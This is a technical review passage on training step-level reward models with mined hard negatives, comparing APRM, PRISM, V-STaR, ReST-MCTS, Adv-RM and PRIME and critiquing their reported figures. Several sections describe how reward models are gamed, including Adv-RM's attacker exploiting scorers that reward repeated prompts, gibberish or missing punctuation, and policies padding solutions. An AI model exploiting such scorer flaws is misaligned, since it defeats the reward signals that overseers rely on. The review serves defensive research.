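APRM beats ReST-MCTS with every solver, by 2.3 points on average. Juneja and colleagues report 3.4 points, but neither a plain average nor one weighted by the number of problems gives that figure. They also report their largest gain, 5.3 points, on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But their JEEBench scores give an average gain of 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 on OlympiadBench.

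On MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, APRM matches ReST-MCTS for one solver and is slightly behind for the other three. All of its advantage comes from less familiar problems. This would be expected if the scorer had learned to recognise errors in general, but the samples are small. The spacing of the OlympiadBench scores suggests a test set of 236 problems, so 5.2 points is about 12 problems.

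The experiment changes the solver, the search and the problems at once. The results don't include how often the scorer accepts its own generator's wrong steps after training, so the diagonal of the transfer table is missing. They also don't include false positives for each solver. The results support the modest claim that errors written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can help when much larger models from other families do the reasoning. They provide no evidence about transfer between searches, because the experiment used only one.

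### The reported decline with stronger solvers

Juneja and colleagues also claim that scorers trained on non-adaptive data become less useful as solvers get larger. They report that ReST-MCTS beats prompting by 1.6 points with Gemma-3-12B but trails it by 7.6 points with Gemma-3-27B. If true, this would be a strong reason to keep generating new negatives.

The drop comes from a single printed average. For ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, the table gives 72.6%, but the five scores beside it are 93.2, 70.3, 84.3, 90.6 and 61.2, which average 79.9%. Most of the other printed averages fit a calculation that weights each benchmark by its number of problems. That calculation gives 82.6% here, so 72.6% is probably a typing error. (The headings for two of the benchmarks, AIME25 and AMC, also seem to be swapped. Several scores under AMC are multiples of one thirtieth, and a year of AIME has 30 problems.)

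Correcting the average removes the decline. From the smallest solver to the largest, ReST-MCTS gains 1.3, 0.7, 2.2 and 1.8 points with plain averages, or 1.6, 1.0, 2.4 and 2.2 with weighted ones. The other scorers with fixed training data show no steady decline either. A scorer built with the Math-Shepherd recipe trails Tree of Thoughts by 2.5, 11.0, 14.3 and 2.1 points, so the gap is smallest with the largest solver.

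APRM's gain rises with solver size in the unweighted averages, from 3.1 to 4.4 points, but in the weighted averages it peaks with Gemma-3-27B and then falls. Size is also a poor guide to strength among these solvers. With majority voting over five samples, GPT-OSS-20B beat the larger Gemma-3-27B on the weighted average, 62.2% to 58.4%.

### An undefined baseline and an odd pattern

The "Hard Neg." baseline in the same table seems to be the most relevant comparison for mining. It averaged 80.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as the solver and 76.2% with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 83.3% and 81.8% for APRM. The baseline also scored lower than ReST-MCTS with both solvers. A step-level version of Adv-RM, an earlier adversarial method for scorers of whole answers, scored lower still.

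But the paper doesn't define "Hard Neg.", so we can't tell from the result whether fixed hard negatives are worse than ones that keep changing. The printed averages also put APRM's lead with Gemma-3-27B at 9.0 points instead of 5.6, because the benchmarks are weighted in APRM's average but not in this baseline's.

On SciBench, a collection of university science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with each solver. But with Gemma-3-12B, both trained scorers did worse than Tree of Thoughts, which got 47.6% against 43.2% for APRM and 41.8% for ReST-MCTS. With that solver, APRM's score is 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS's, in relative terms, in each of ten scientific fields. The gap would normally vary far more across ten small, separate problem sets. The paper gives no explanation, and I would put little weight on these figures as evidence that APRM works outside mathematics.

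### Errors the generator did not write

The scorer's failures are a more useful hint about the limits of transfer. Juneja and colleagues found that it often missed theorems used without their preconditions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, whose signs do not alternate term by term, and the scorer accepted the step. (Juneja and colleagues call this series conditionally convergent, but it diverges, because each run of same-sign terms changes the total by about 2.) In another, the solver used an inequality for concave functions outside the range where the function was concave.

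They suspect that the generator has difficulty producing errors of this kind. That would fit Joo and Klabjan's argument that correcting one error helps mainly with errors the scorer treats as similar. But the evidence is anecdotal, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer might miss these errors even after training on many examples.

Variety in the generator's output seems to help. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, JEEBench and OlympiadBench, the full method averaged 84.7%. Removing the bonus for varied output cut this to 80.4%, slightly below the 81.3% that ReST-MCTS averaged on the same sets. Since the bonus applied to both players, the drop may be due to less stable training rather than a narrower range of errors.

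Juneja and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B as the generator, as the scorer, and as both. It raised solver accuracy more as the generator than as the scorer, and using it for both raised accuracy by about 3.8 points. They suggest that larger generators produce a wider range of errors. But Llama 2 is older and generally weaker at mathematics than Llama 3.1, so it may have helped by making different mistakes rather than by being larger.

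The scorer also worked as a training reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH-500 after training with APRM, 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS scorer, and 80.0% with a reward for the final answer alone. On JEEBench, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. The reward summed the scorer's probabilities over all steps, so a longer solution could earn more. Accuracy still rose, but the results don't show whether the policy padded its solutions or whether the scorer accepted a larger share of the policy's remaining errors.

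### Later steps as negatives

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, needs no generator because it forms pairs from the human labels in PRM800K. These labels yield about 26,000 pairs, each with a right and a wrong step after the same prefix. Adding later steps of the same solution as wrong continuations brings the total to about 220,000 without new labelling.

Some of these negatives are questionable because they are true statements that merely skip some working. A stronger policy might combine two or three lines of algebra into one step that PRISM would have labelled wrong. The scorer could then penalise a good solver for being concise.

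PRISM trains on the difference between the two scores in a pair:

loss = −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the right step, r⁻ is the score of the wrong one, and σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary training pushes each score separately towards 1 or 0. If a right step has 0.85 and a wrong one 0.80, ordinary training treats the 0.80 as a large error, while the pairwise loss only tries to widen the gap of 0.05.

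The two steps in a pair always share a prefix, so the loss doesn't constrain how scores compare across prefixes. A scorer could add 0.1 to the score of every step after one prefix without changing the loss. Beam search compares steps from different prefixes, so that shift could change which candidates survive.

Agrawal and colleagues train on easy pairs before hard ones. They discard pairs in which the scorer rates the wrong step higher than the right one, because they consider these too difficult to learn from reliably. The stages they list begin at a gap of 0.1 and include 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs. A mining loop would do nearly the opposite, because it is designed to collect the pairs that the scorer gets wrong.

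On PRMBench, the extra negatives did little without the pairwise loss.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scorer | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs from the human labels | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs including later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The third row is a reason for caution when comparing two mining searches. If the training loss makes poor use of a good set of negatives, the set might appear not to transfer.

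The PRMBench results by category suggest that the scorer learned most about errors that resemble its negatives. Its score for detecting circular logic rose from 55.0 to 66.0. Circular reasoning resembles a later step placed too early, because both use a conclusion before it is established. The score for inconsistency between steps barely changed, from 67.4 to 67.5, and the score for errors stated with unwarranted confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

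Results on ProcessBench, where the errors come from models' own solutions, are weaker. After three of the four training stages, the scorer had mostly become stricter, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct solutions. Its F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

### One set of negatives in three uses

Agrawal and colleagues tested the retrained scorer with best-of-N and with beam search. They used 100 MATH-500 problems and the AIME 2024 problems for mathematics, and LiveCodeBench for programming. They report gains in every setting, of up to 33% with best-of-N and up to 22% with beam search. The MATH-500 gains held for a small Qwen policy and for Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different family than the scorer.

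This is the best evidence so far that one set of negatives can help under more than one search and policy. But these negatives didn't come from a search, so the result doesn't show whether negatives mined with best-of-N would protect a scorer against beam search.

The size of the benefit is hard to judge because, on 100 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about five points. Both searches also chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote, which can produce the right answer despite some bad rankings. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a majority vote removed most of beam search's disadvantage without retraining.

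PRISM's third use was as a reward for training a small Qwen policy. Replacing the original scorer with PRISM raised the policy's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K, from 3.6% to 9.6% on AMC, and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell slightly on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench and stayed at zero on AIME. Most of the gain came on GSM8K, whose problems are the easiest of the six sets.

### Negatives that give away their author

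APRM's training data takes its correct steps from the worked solutions in MATH and its wrong steps from Llama, so the scorer could reduce its training errors by learning to recognise Llama's style. PRISM's pairs avoid this weakness.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen, though with a scorer for image captions rather than reasoning steps. The scorer uses the internal features of a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and training changes only the weights that combine those features, 2,048 of them in the smallest version. Since the rest of the model can't change, the training pairs have a large effect on what the scorer learns.

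In one experiment, the scorer was trained to prefer a human caption to the policy's caption for the same image. It then got only 36% of comparisons right on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%. When it chose among 16 captions written by the policy, 41–43% of its choices mentioned an object missing from the picture, compared with 37–41% of random choices. The scorer had learned to distinguish human captions from model captions, which doesn't help it choose among captions all written by a model.

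The mathematics explains why. For pairs drawn independently from two sources, the best possible score is

s = (1/β) ln(p/q) + C

where p is the probability of the response under the source of the preferred examples, q is its probability under the source of the rejected ones, and β and C are constants. The score rises with anything that makes a response more typical of the first source, whether that is accuracy, length or style. A simple weighted sum of features can only approximate this, but it learns from the same differences.

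Mining after a change of policy could create the same shortcut. Suppose a developer keeps right steps from an old policy and adds only wrong steps mined from a new one. A scorer that rejected everything in the new policy's style would have a false-positive rate of zero on that policy's steps, but it would also reject all the right ones. It might be no better at judging a third policy. Adding right steps from the same mining run would remove that stylistic cue.

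APRM probably doesn't depend entirely on this shortcut. Its checker keeps the rewritten steps close to the originals, and its scorer did well on PRM800K, where a model wrote both the right and the wrong steps. But the experiments don't measure how much of what the scorer learned was style.

### Constructed errors and a policy's own errors

A scorer can still fail to select more truthful captions when both captions in each training pair have the same author. Li and colleagues also trained a scorer to prefer the policy's captions to edited copies of them. Its benchmark accuracy was 69%, but the captions it chose were no more truthful than captions picked at random.

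In a further test that helps explain this, Li and colleagues added captions with deliberate errors to the real candidates. Every scorer ranked the original caption above a copy with one edit at least 93% of the time, yet the truthfulness of the final choice did not change. The scorers could detect deliberate errors but could not identify the most accurate of the policy's own captions.

Scorers with similar accuracy on one benchmark can differ more on another test. Li and colleagues trained two scorers on different quarters of the same edited captions. The scorers got 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on a separate test of hallucinated content.

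Training on the policy's own mistakes worked better. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to find right and wrong outputs among the policy's samples and formed 3,462 pairs from them. Captions chosen by the retrained scorer mentioned a missing object less often than the policy's single most likely captions, by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When they left one set of captioning prompts out of the training data, the reduction on that set was still 4.1 points. This is transfer to new prompts for a familiar task, and the same kind of check produced both the labels and the final measurement.

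The result seems to conflict with APRM and PRISM, where constructed errors improved the choice among real solutions. This may be because those methods trained language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rather than a small set of weights, or because a constructed algebra error may resemble a real one more closely than an edited caption resembles a real hallucination. Neither explanation has been tested.

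Training on the policy's own errors made the scorer better at choosing among that policy's captions but worse at judging other models' responses. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which compares such responses, fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The mix of tasks may account for part of the drop, since about 70% of the new pairs were right and wrong answers to questions, and the benchmark also covers many other tasks.

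## Repeated mining as the policy and the scorer change

If step scorers behave like Li and colleagues' caption scorer, negatives mined once will lose value as the policy improves. The obvious response is to mine again after every update. A second round can find errors that the first retraining missed or introduced, but it requires another search and more labels, so it is worthwhile only if it finds something the first round did not.

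### Ten rounds of convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues collected most of PRM800K in ten rounds of mining, retraining the scorer between rounds but keeping the policy fixed. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in these rounds ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. Because the same policy generated both the correct and the incorrect steps, the scorer could not separate them by differences in style between policies.

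Human labels were too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to collect again with a different selection rule, so they tested selection on smaller models, and their large scorer provided the labels. They trained a small scorer, the selector, on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they kept, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. They then trained new scorers on the kept solutions and tested them with best-of-500.

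Lightman and colleagues estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The scorer trained on the largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. They suspect the set lacked diversity, because 200 is a large share of the 1,000 samples it was selected from. The pool can also contain too few wrong solutions. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 1,000 samples contain about 100 wrong solutions, but the selection rule requires 160 of the 200 to be wrong. When the policy improves between rounds, the pool must grow to supply the same number of negatives.

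All of this gain came from a selector they trained only once. When they retrained the selector repeatedly on all the labels so far, training became unstable, they could not work out why, and the scorers were no better. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it. Because the experiment was unstable, it is weak evidence against repetition, but it also doesn't show whether PRM800K needed ten rounds.

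### Three rounds of 16 against one round of 48

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, built a loop in which the policy changes too. Their scorer judges whole solutions, not steps. They ran three rounds, each with four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on all the right solutions collected so far.
2. Sample 16 solutions per problem from this new policy.
3. Check the final answers or, for programming problems, run tests.
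4. Add the right solutions to the policy's training data and all the solutions to the scorer's.

The final scorer trains on pairs from all three rounds, and each pair has a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. The wrong solutions are the policy's ordinary errors, not hard negatives in the strict sense, because no search against the scorer selected them.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared three rounds of 16 sampled solutions per problem with a single round of 48. The three rounds gave better best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They also did better on two harder test sets that had supplied no training problems. Hosseini and colleagues credit the better quality of data collected in rounds. However, each scorer chose among solutions from the policy trained in its own loop, and the three-round policy was stronger. More right answers among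 the 64 candidates would raise accuracy even if the two scorers were equally good.

They also report that on MBPP, accuracy rose more between successive versions of the scorer than between successive versions of the policy. This suggests that the scorer improved, but later versions had trained on more solutions as well as newer ones. The comparison with 48 solutions holds the amount of data fixed but not the policy. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3%.

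In another variant, Hosseini and colleagues used the scorer to choose training data. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept the highest-scoring correct ones, up to eight, along with about as many incorrect ones. This brought no substantial gain. It was a weak test of mining, though, because the scorer already judges high-scoring correct solutions accurately. Mining would have kept the highest-scoring incorrect solutions.

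Pooling the rounds could also give the scorer a shortcut. Suppose the first policy solves 30% of its attempts at a problem and the last policy solves 60%, with 16 attempts each. The last policy supplies 67% of the right solutions and 36% of the wrong ones. If the developer pairs right and wrong solutions at random, the right solution is the newer one in 42% of pairs and the older one in 12%. The scorer can do fairly well by preferring the newer policy's style, as Li and colleagues' scorer did with human captions. The effect may be small here because all the policies start from the same base model. Pairing solutions only within a round would remove it.

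### Loops that mine with tree search

*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024), which served as a baseline for APRM, is closer to step-level mining. In each round, it runs a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses the current policy and scorer and scores unfinished prefixes. Correct solutions from the tree train the policy, and prefixes on or next to a correct path train the scorer.

The scorer's target reflects progress as well as correctness. For step k, it is

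vₖ = max(vₖ₋₁ ± (1 − vₖ₋₁)/(mₖ + 1), 0)

where v₀ is 0 and the sign is plus for a right step and minus for a wrong one. For a right step, mₖ is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer. For a wrong step, it is the number that was needed before the step.

In the six-step algebra problem, each correct step raises the target by a sixth, so it is 0.67 after step 4. A correct step 5 would raise it to 0.83, while the false line 5x = 6x − 7 lowers it to 0.56, which is still above the target of 0.50 after a correct step 3. Greedy best-first search could therefore expand the false line before a shorter, correct prefix, even if the scorer had learned its targets perfectly. A transfer table with a cutoff of 0.5 would also count the false line as accepted, so the cutoff has to suit the kind of score.

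This way of collecting data supplies no negatives from a question if the scorer's errors keep the right answer out of the tree. A step counts as right if some path through it in the tree reaches the right answer, so a tree without the right answer has no right path from which to calculate targets. A developer would probably want negatives from these questions most of all.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues ran two rounds with three policies, using the same questions in both. The table shows each policy's accuracy without search. The average also includes a set of difficult Chinese exam questions.

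| Policy | Stage | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average of three sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Start | 20.8% | 27.3% | 24.8% |
| | Round 1 | 31.4% | 24.2% | 27.6% |
| | Round 2 | 34.3% | 27.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B MetaMATH | Start | 29.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| | Round 1 | 31.1% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| | Round 2 | 24.4% | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| SciGLM-6B | Start | 25.2% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
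| | Round 1 | 24.9% | 25.3% | 33.8% |
| | Round 2 | 23.9% | 31.8% | 35.9% |

The average rises in every round. In the second round, however, MATH accuracy falls for two of the three policies, even though most of the training questions were mathematical. For those two, the second-round gain comes entirely from the other two sets. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so SciGLM's gain of 6.6 points there is 13 more correct answers.

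The results with search are more favourable. On MATH, with the same number of tokens, tree search did not consistently beat a majority vote after one round. After further rounds it reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote. Both the policy and the scorer had changed by then, and the main experiments do not include a single-round comparison with the same total amount of data. The loop also used tree search to mine and to test, so the result does not measure transfer between different search procedures.

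A later loop, rStar-Math by Guan and colleagues, ran for four rounds. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, says the method starts from 747,000 mathematics problems and uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve a small policy and its scorer together. Every step includes Python code, which the system runs as a check. This catches some faulty steps, but code that solves 5x = 6x − 7 runs without error and returns 7 even if that is the wrong equation for the problem. The survey reports 90.0% on MATH for a 7-billion-parameter policy after the fourth round. This final score shows that the whole loop works well, but it doesn't measure how much the second, third and fourth rounds added.

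### An attack that fails after two rounds

Adv-RM gives a clearer reason to stop. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, work with scorers of whole chatbot responses. They train an attacker, a language model that learns to write responses the target scorer likes and a second scorer dislikes. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second scorer's, and λ is usually above 1. This applies only if R₁ beats the average score of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward.

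The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts in a simulated setting, where a large scorer stood in for human judgement. It also worked on three leading public scorers, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of those attacks. One scorer gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third rewarded text without punctuation.

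To repair a scorer, Bukharin and colleagues pair each bad response with an ordinary one, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data, and retrain from scratch. They then train a new attacker against the new scorer. The scorers became harder to attack with each round, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the scorers also did best after two rounds, with minimal gain from more.

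The target scorer may still have errors after an attack fails. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker misses responses that both scorers overrate. Retraining may also make the target more like the second scorer, and the attack would then fail partly because the two share errors. A different search might still find those errors.

In the simulated setting, about 1,000 negatives gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacker's responses are not very varied. Once an attacker has found one trick that works, such as leaving out punctuation, its training does little to push it toward others. Beam search could cause the same problem if near-copies of one overrated prefix fill the beam.

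Attacks on one public scorer seldom worked on another, with weak transfer in one case and none between the two Nemotron scorers. A scorer retrained from scratch may likewise have some errors that its predecessor did not, though successive versions should have more in common than scorers from different projects.

Results were more encouraging for policies trained simply to maximise the repaired scorer's reward. On real preference data, they stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary scorer. Negatives from deliberate attacks therefore helped against a different kind of optimization. In the simulated setting, the policies' peak performance improved only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Two rounds also tripled the total compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

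### Updating the scorer during policy training

A loop can also update the scorer throughout the policy's training instead of waiting for a round to end, as in PRIME, by Cui and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the current policy writes several solutions to each problem, and PRIME updates the scorer with their outcome labels. The policy's reward then combines the scorer's step rewards with the outcomes.

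PRIME can do this without step labels because its scorer is "implicit". The scorer is itself a language model, and it rewards each token by

r = β ln(π_φ / π_ref)

where π_φ is the probability that the scorer gives the token, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, and β is a constant. Training adds up the rewards over the whole solution, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and fits it to the outcome label. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a mismatch here, since training fits only whole solutions but the scorer then has to judge prefixes.

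In the algebra problem, suppose the scorer gives the solution with the bracket slip a total of −3, which corresponds to a 5% chance of being right. It could reach that total by giving −5.5 to the slip and 0.5 to every other step. It could also give −5.5 to the first step, where the solver only names the numerator x, and 0.5 to every other step, including the slip. Both assignments fit the label equally well. Other solutions that begin the same way and succeed would help locate the error, but a single fresh negative shows only that there is an error somewhere in the solution.

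*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many turns. It notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is a plain success or failure, and instead trains its scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task. The reference model is the policy from just before the update. If the scorer gives a step a probability of 0.2 and the old policy gives it 0.1, the reward is 0.69β. If the policy's probability later rises to 0.4 and the scorer doesn't change, the reward becomes −0.69β. This limits how far a policy can exploit an overrated step, but also limits the reward for good steps.

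Joint training has become fairly common. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists RL-Tango, which trains a policy and a scorer together, and RL^V, which trains one model for both jobs. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, provide the most useful test of whether fresh data matters. They train a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. In the main version, the pairs always come from the current policy, while in the control they come from eight programs per problem that the original model wrote before training. Training on current programs gave higher accuracy on all three programming benchmarks.

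This is fairly direct evidence that fresh data helps, because the control also trains on both tasks. But one model does both tasks, so better comparison data could have made it a better programmer too, and final accuracy doesn't separate the two effects. The comparison concerns whole programs, and neither version selects wrong programs because they scored highly.

Singh and colleagues also describe two ways joint training can fail. The model may learn to give every program a middling score, which is never far wrong but doesn't help choose between programs. They prevent this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may also learn to write empty programs, since these are easy to recognise as wrong and so earn a high reward for verification. To prevent that, they train on a pair only if at least one of its programs is correct. Mining for high-scoring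 errors partly protects against the second problem, because an empty program that the scorer already rejects would not qualify as a hard negative.

### More data, newer data and a better policy

Most of these loops change several things at once. By the second round, the scorer has more training data, the data comes from a newer policy, and the mining search runs against a newer scorer. The policy that supplies the test solutions is usually better too. If accuracy rises, any of these changes could be the cause.

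To separate them, a developer could train several copies of the same initial scorer for the same number of steps. Each copy would get 5,000 negatives from the first round, and all but one would get another 5,000 from one of four sources.

| Extra negatives | Policy that writes them | Scorer that the search runs against | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | Baseline |
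| 5,000 old | Original | Original | Effect of more data, against the baseline |
| 5,000 new | Original | Retrained | Effect of a newer scorer, against the old negatives |
| 5,000 new | Improved | Original | Effect of a newer policy, against the old negatives |
| 5,000 new | Improved | Retrained | Effect of both together |

The extra old negatives have to be as hard as the first 5,000. Taking them from further down the same ranking would make them easier and give the new negatives an unfair advantage. Running the original search on more questions avoids this, as long as the new negatives also come from additional questions.

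The developer would then test every scorer with both policies. If new negatives from the improved policy help only when that policy writes the solutions, the first round left the scorer with errors specific to the new policy. If they help equally with both policies, they may just be more varied. If extra negatives from the old policy help as much as the new ones, the first round was too small, and the developer could have mined more at the start.

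These comparisons would also make a plateau easier to interpret. V-STaR's small fourth-round gain could mean that the policy had stopped producing new kinds of errors, or that the scorer could not learn from the errors the policy produced. In the second case, the remedy would be a larger scorer or better labels rather than another round.

### Old errors that come back

Repeated mining can also reverse earlier gains. Suppose the scorer learns to reject bracket slips in the first round. The second search then finds few slips with high scores, so the second batch contains almost none. If the scorer trains only on that batch, it may start to accept slips again. The third search would then find them, and the loop could alternate between two weaknesses without fixing both.

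The loops differ in how exposed they are to forgetting. As written, the ReST-MCTS algorithm keeps training the previous scorer on only the new round's data. V-STaR trains its final scorer on the data from every round, and Adv-RM adds new pairs to the old ones and retrains from scratch. APRM and DAgger also keep earlier data, which prevented forgetting in Cieślak and Łubiński's classifiers.

Keeping every negative also dilutes the newest ones. If each round adds 1,000 negatives and the scorer trains on all of them equally, the newest 1,000 are only a tenth of the data by round ten. A developer could instead draw half of each training batch from the newest negatives and half from the 9,000 older ones. The scorer would then train on each new negative nine times as often as each old one. But if the new negatives are near-copies of one another, this could cause the overfitting that Bukharin and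 colleagues suspect in Adv-RM. Removing near-duplicates first would reduce that risk and leave more room for rare old errors.

One way to check for forgetting is to run the first round's search with the first round's policy against the latest scorer, using new questions. If the false-positive rate has risen since the first retraining, the scorer has lost some of its earlier protection during the later rounds. Scoring the stored negatives again isn't enough, because the scorer has trained on them and may reject those examples while still accepting new ones of the same kind.

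## Crossed training and test conditions in other scoring tasks

The transfer table for step scorers is hard to fill in partly because every mined step needs a label. In some other tasks, a program can easily label examples as right or wrong, and researchers have trained a scorer under one condition and tested it under several. Their results form small transfer tables, though none involves step-by-step reasoning.

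### Training beam against test beam

*Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (Wiseman and Rush, 2016) includes a table that crosses training and test conditions for word ordering, the task of putting a sentence's shuffled words back in order. The model builds the sentence one word at a time with beam search. Such models usually learn to predict the next word after a correct beginning, so training doesn't expose them to their own mistakes.

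Wiseman and Rush ran beam search during training as well. With a training beam of K, the loss at each word is

Δ × [1 − f(correct prefix) + f(K-th best prefix)]

where f is the model's score. In this task, Δ is 0 if the correct prefix leads the K-th best by at least 1, and 1 otherwise. If the correct prefix scores 2.0 and the sixth-best scores 2.4, a model training with K = 6 incurs a loss of 1.4. The search then restarts from the correct prefix, so one early mistake doesn't waste the rest of the sentence. At the last word, the correct sentence has to beat every other candidate by the margin.

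Because the correct prefix must outscore the last-place candidate on the beam, a training beam of K corresponds to a test beam of K − 1. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the correct sentence. Matched pairs are in bold.

| Training | Test beam of 1 | Test beam of 5 | Test beam of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, without search | 26.11 | 30.20 | 31.04 |
| Beam of 2 | **30.59** | 31.23 | 30.26 |
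| Beam of 6 | 28.20 | **34.22** | 34.67 |
| Beam of 11 | 26.88 | 34.42 | **34.88** |

Training with a beam of 6 or 11 made little difference when the test beam was 5 or 10. Training with a beam of 2 added 4.5 points under greedy search but only 1.0 with a test beam of 5, and with a test beam of 10 the model did worse than one trained without search. A narrow training beam contains few wrong prefixes, so the model may have had little training in scoring them, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

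The widest training beam added only 0.8 points under greedy search. This seems to contradict the invented transfer table, where negatives from a stronger search helped under every weaker one, but the loss explains much of the difference. With K = 11, a correct prefix in third place incurs no loss if its score exceeds the eleventh's by 1, yet greedy search would drop it. A PRM trained to mark steps right or wrong has no such leeway, because 5x = 6x − 7 is false at any beam width. The narrow beam's failure is therefore the more relevant warning for mining.

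These are single results on a development set, so a gap of 0.2 points means little. The search-trained models were also trained under a rule that each word may appear only once, while the rule applied to the ordinary model only at test time. This difference does not affect comparisons between training beams. In a separate parsing task, a model trained with a beam of 6 did worse than the ordinary model under greedy search (85.1% against 87.3%) but better with a test beam of 5 (91.3% against 88.5%). In translation, the same training beam improved results with all three test beams, and the gain was largest with a test beam of 5.

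Word ordering also has one reference answer per question, so a program can detect immediately when the search has dropped it. A mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, so if the reference solution calls the numerator x, this method would treat the valid opening with 2k and 5k as an error. The word-ordering search also has no separate policy, since it considers every allowed next word, so the table can't show what happens when the policy changes.

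### A right answer that the search threw away

A beam search can return a wrong sequence even when the scorer gives the correct one a higher score. *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search* (Huang, Fayong and Guo, 2012) shows how this affects training. Its scorer is a perceptron, which sums weighted feature counts. Whenever the search returns a wrong sequence, training adds the correct sequence's feature counts to the weights and subtracts those of the wrong one.

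The number of updates is at most R²/δ², where R is the largest difference in features between a correct sequence and a wrong one, and δ is the margin by which the best possible weights separate them. The proof requires every update to fix a violation, meaning that the wrong sequence scored at least as high as the correct one. Exact search guarantees this, but beam search doesn't because it can drop the beginning of a correct sequence that would have scored highest once complete.

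One example is the sentence "fruit flies fly", whose correct tags are noun, noun, verb. After two updates with greedy search, the scorer rates the correct tags 2 points higher than the tags the search returns. Training still adjusts the weights, and the loop never ends.

One remedy, called early update, compares the two sequences only up to the point where the correct one drops out of the beam. Another, max-violation, compares them up to the point where the wrong prefix outscores the correct one by the most. In a parsing task with a beam of 8, the standard update reached 79.1% accuracy, early update 92.1% and max-violation 92.2%. Roughly half of the standard updates in parsing were invalid. Max-violation trained in about a third of the time early update took. In tagging, which is an easier search problem, the three methods were within 0.03 points of one another with a beam of 7.

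Mining with beam search has a similar problem. Suppose the search returns x = 7 because it dropped the correct line, 5x = 6x − 14, at step 5. The full correct solution might have scored higher than the returned one if the search had kept it. In that case, a training pair of the two finished solutions would teach the scorer nothing about the bad decision, while a pair of the two competing lines at step 5 would. Labels on individual steps are safer because the false line is false regardless of what the search did.

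The proof doesn't extend to PRMs because it assumes a linear scorer and perfectly separable data. Huang and colleagues also report each result for a single beam size rather than crossing training and test beam sizes. Their work is most useful for deciding which prefixes to keep from a mining run.

### Training on the places the search visits

In *Learning Optimal Tree Models under Beam Search*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied recommendation systems that arrange millions of items as the leaves of a tree. Beam search works down from the root, using a scorer that rates each branch. The usual training label for a branch is whether any item below it is relevant to the user.

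Search can miss the best items even when estimates of that label are exact. Suppose branch A has two items that are each 60% likely to be relevant, and branch B has one at 80% and one at 10%. If the items are independent, the chance of at least one relevant item is 84% under A and 82% under B, so greedy search enters A and misses the best item. In a simulation with 1,000 items and unlimited training data, the item that greedy search found was on average 5.9 percentage points less likely to be relevant than the best one. With a beam of 50, the average loss per item was 1.1 points.

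Zhuo and colleagues therefore label each branch by its most promising item, so that beam search of any width finds the best items if the scores are exact. This labeling problem matters less in mathematics. Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis implies that when finished answers are either right or wrong, exact success rates don't mislead beam search in this way.

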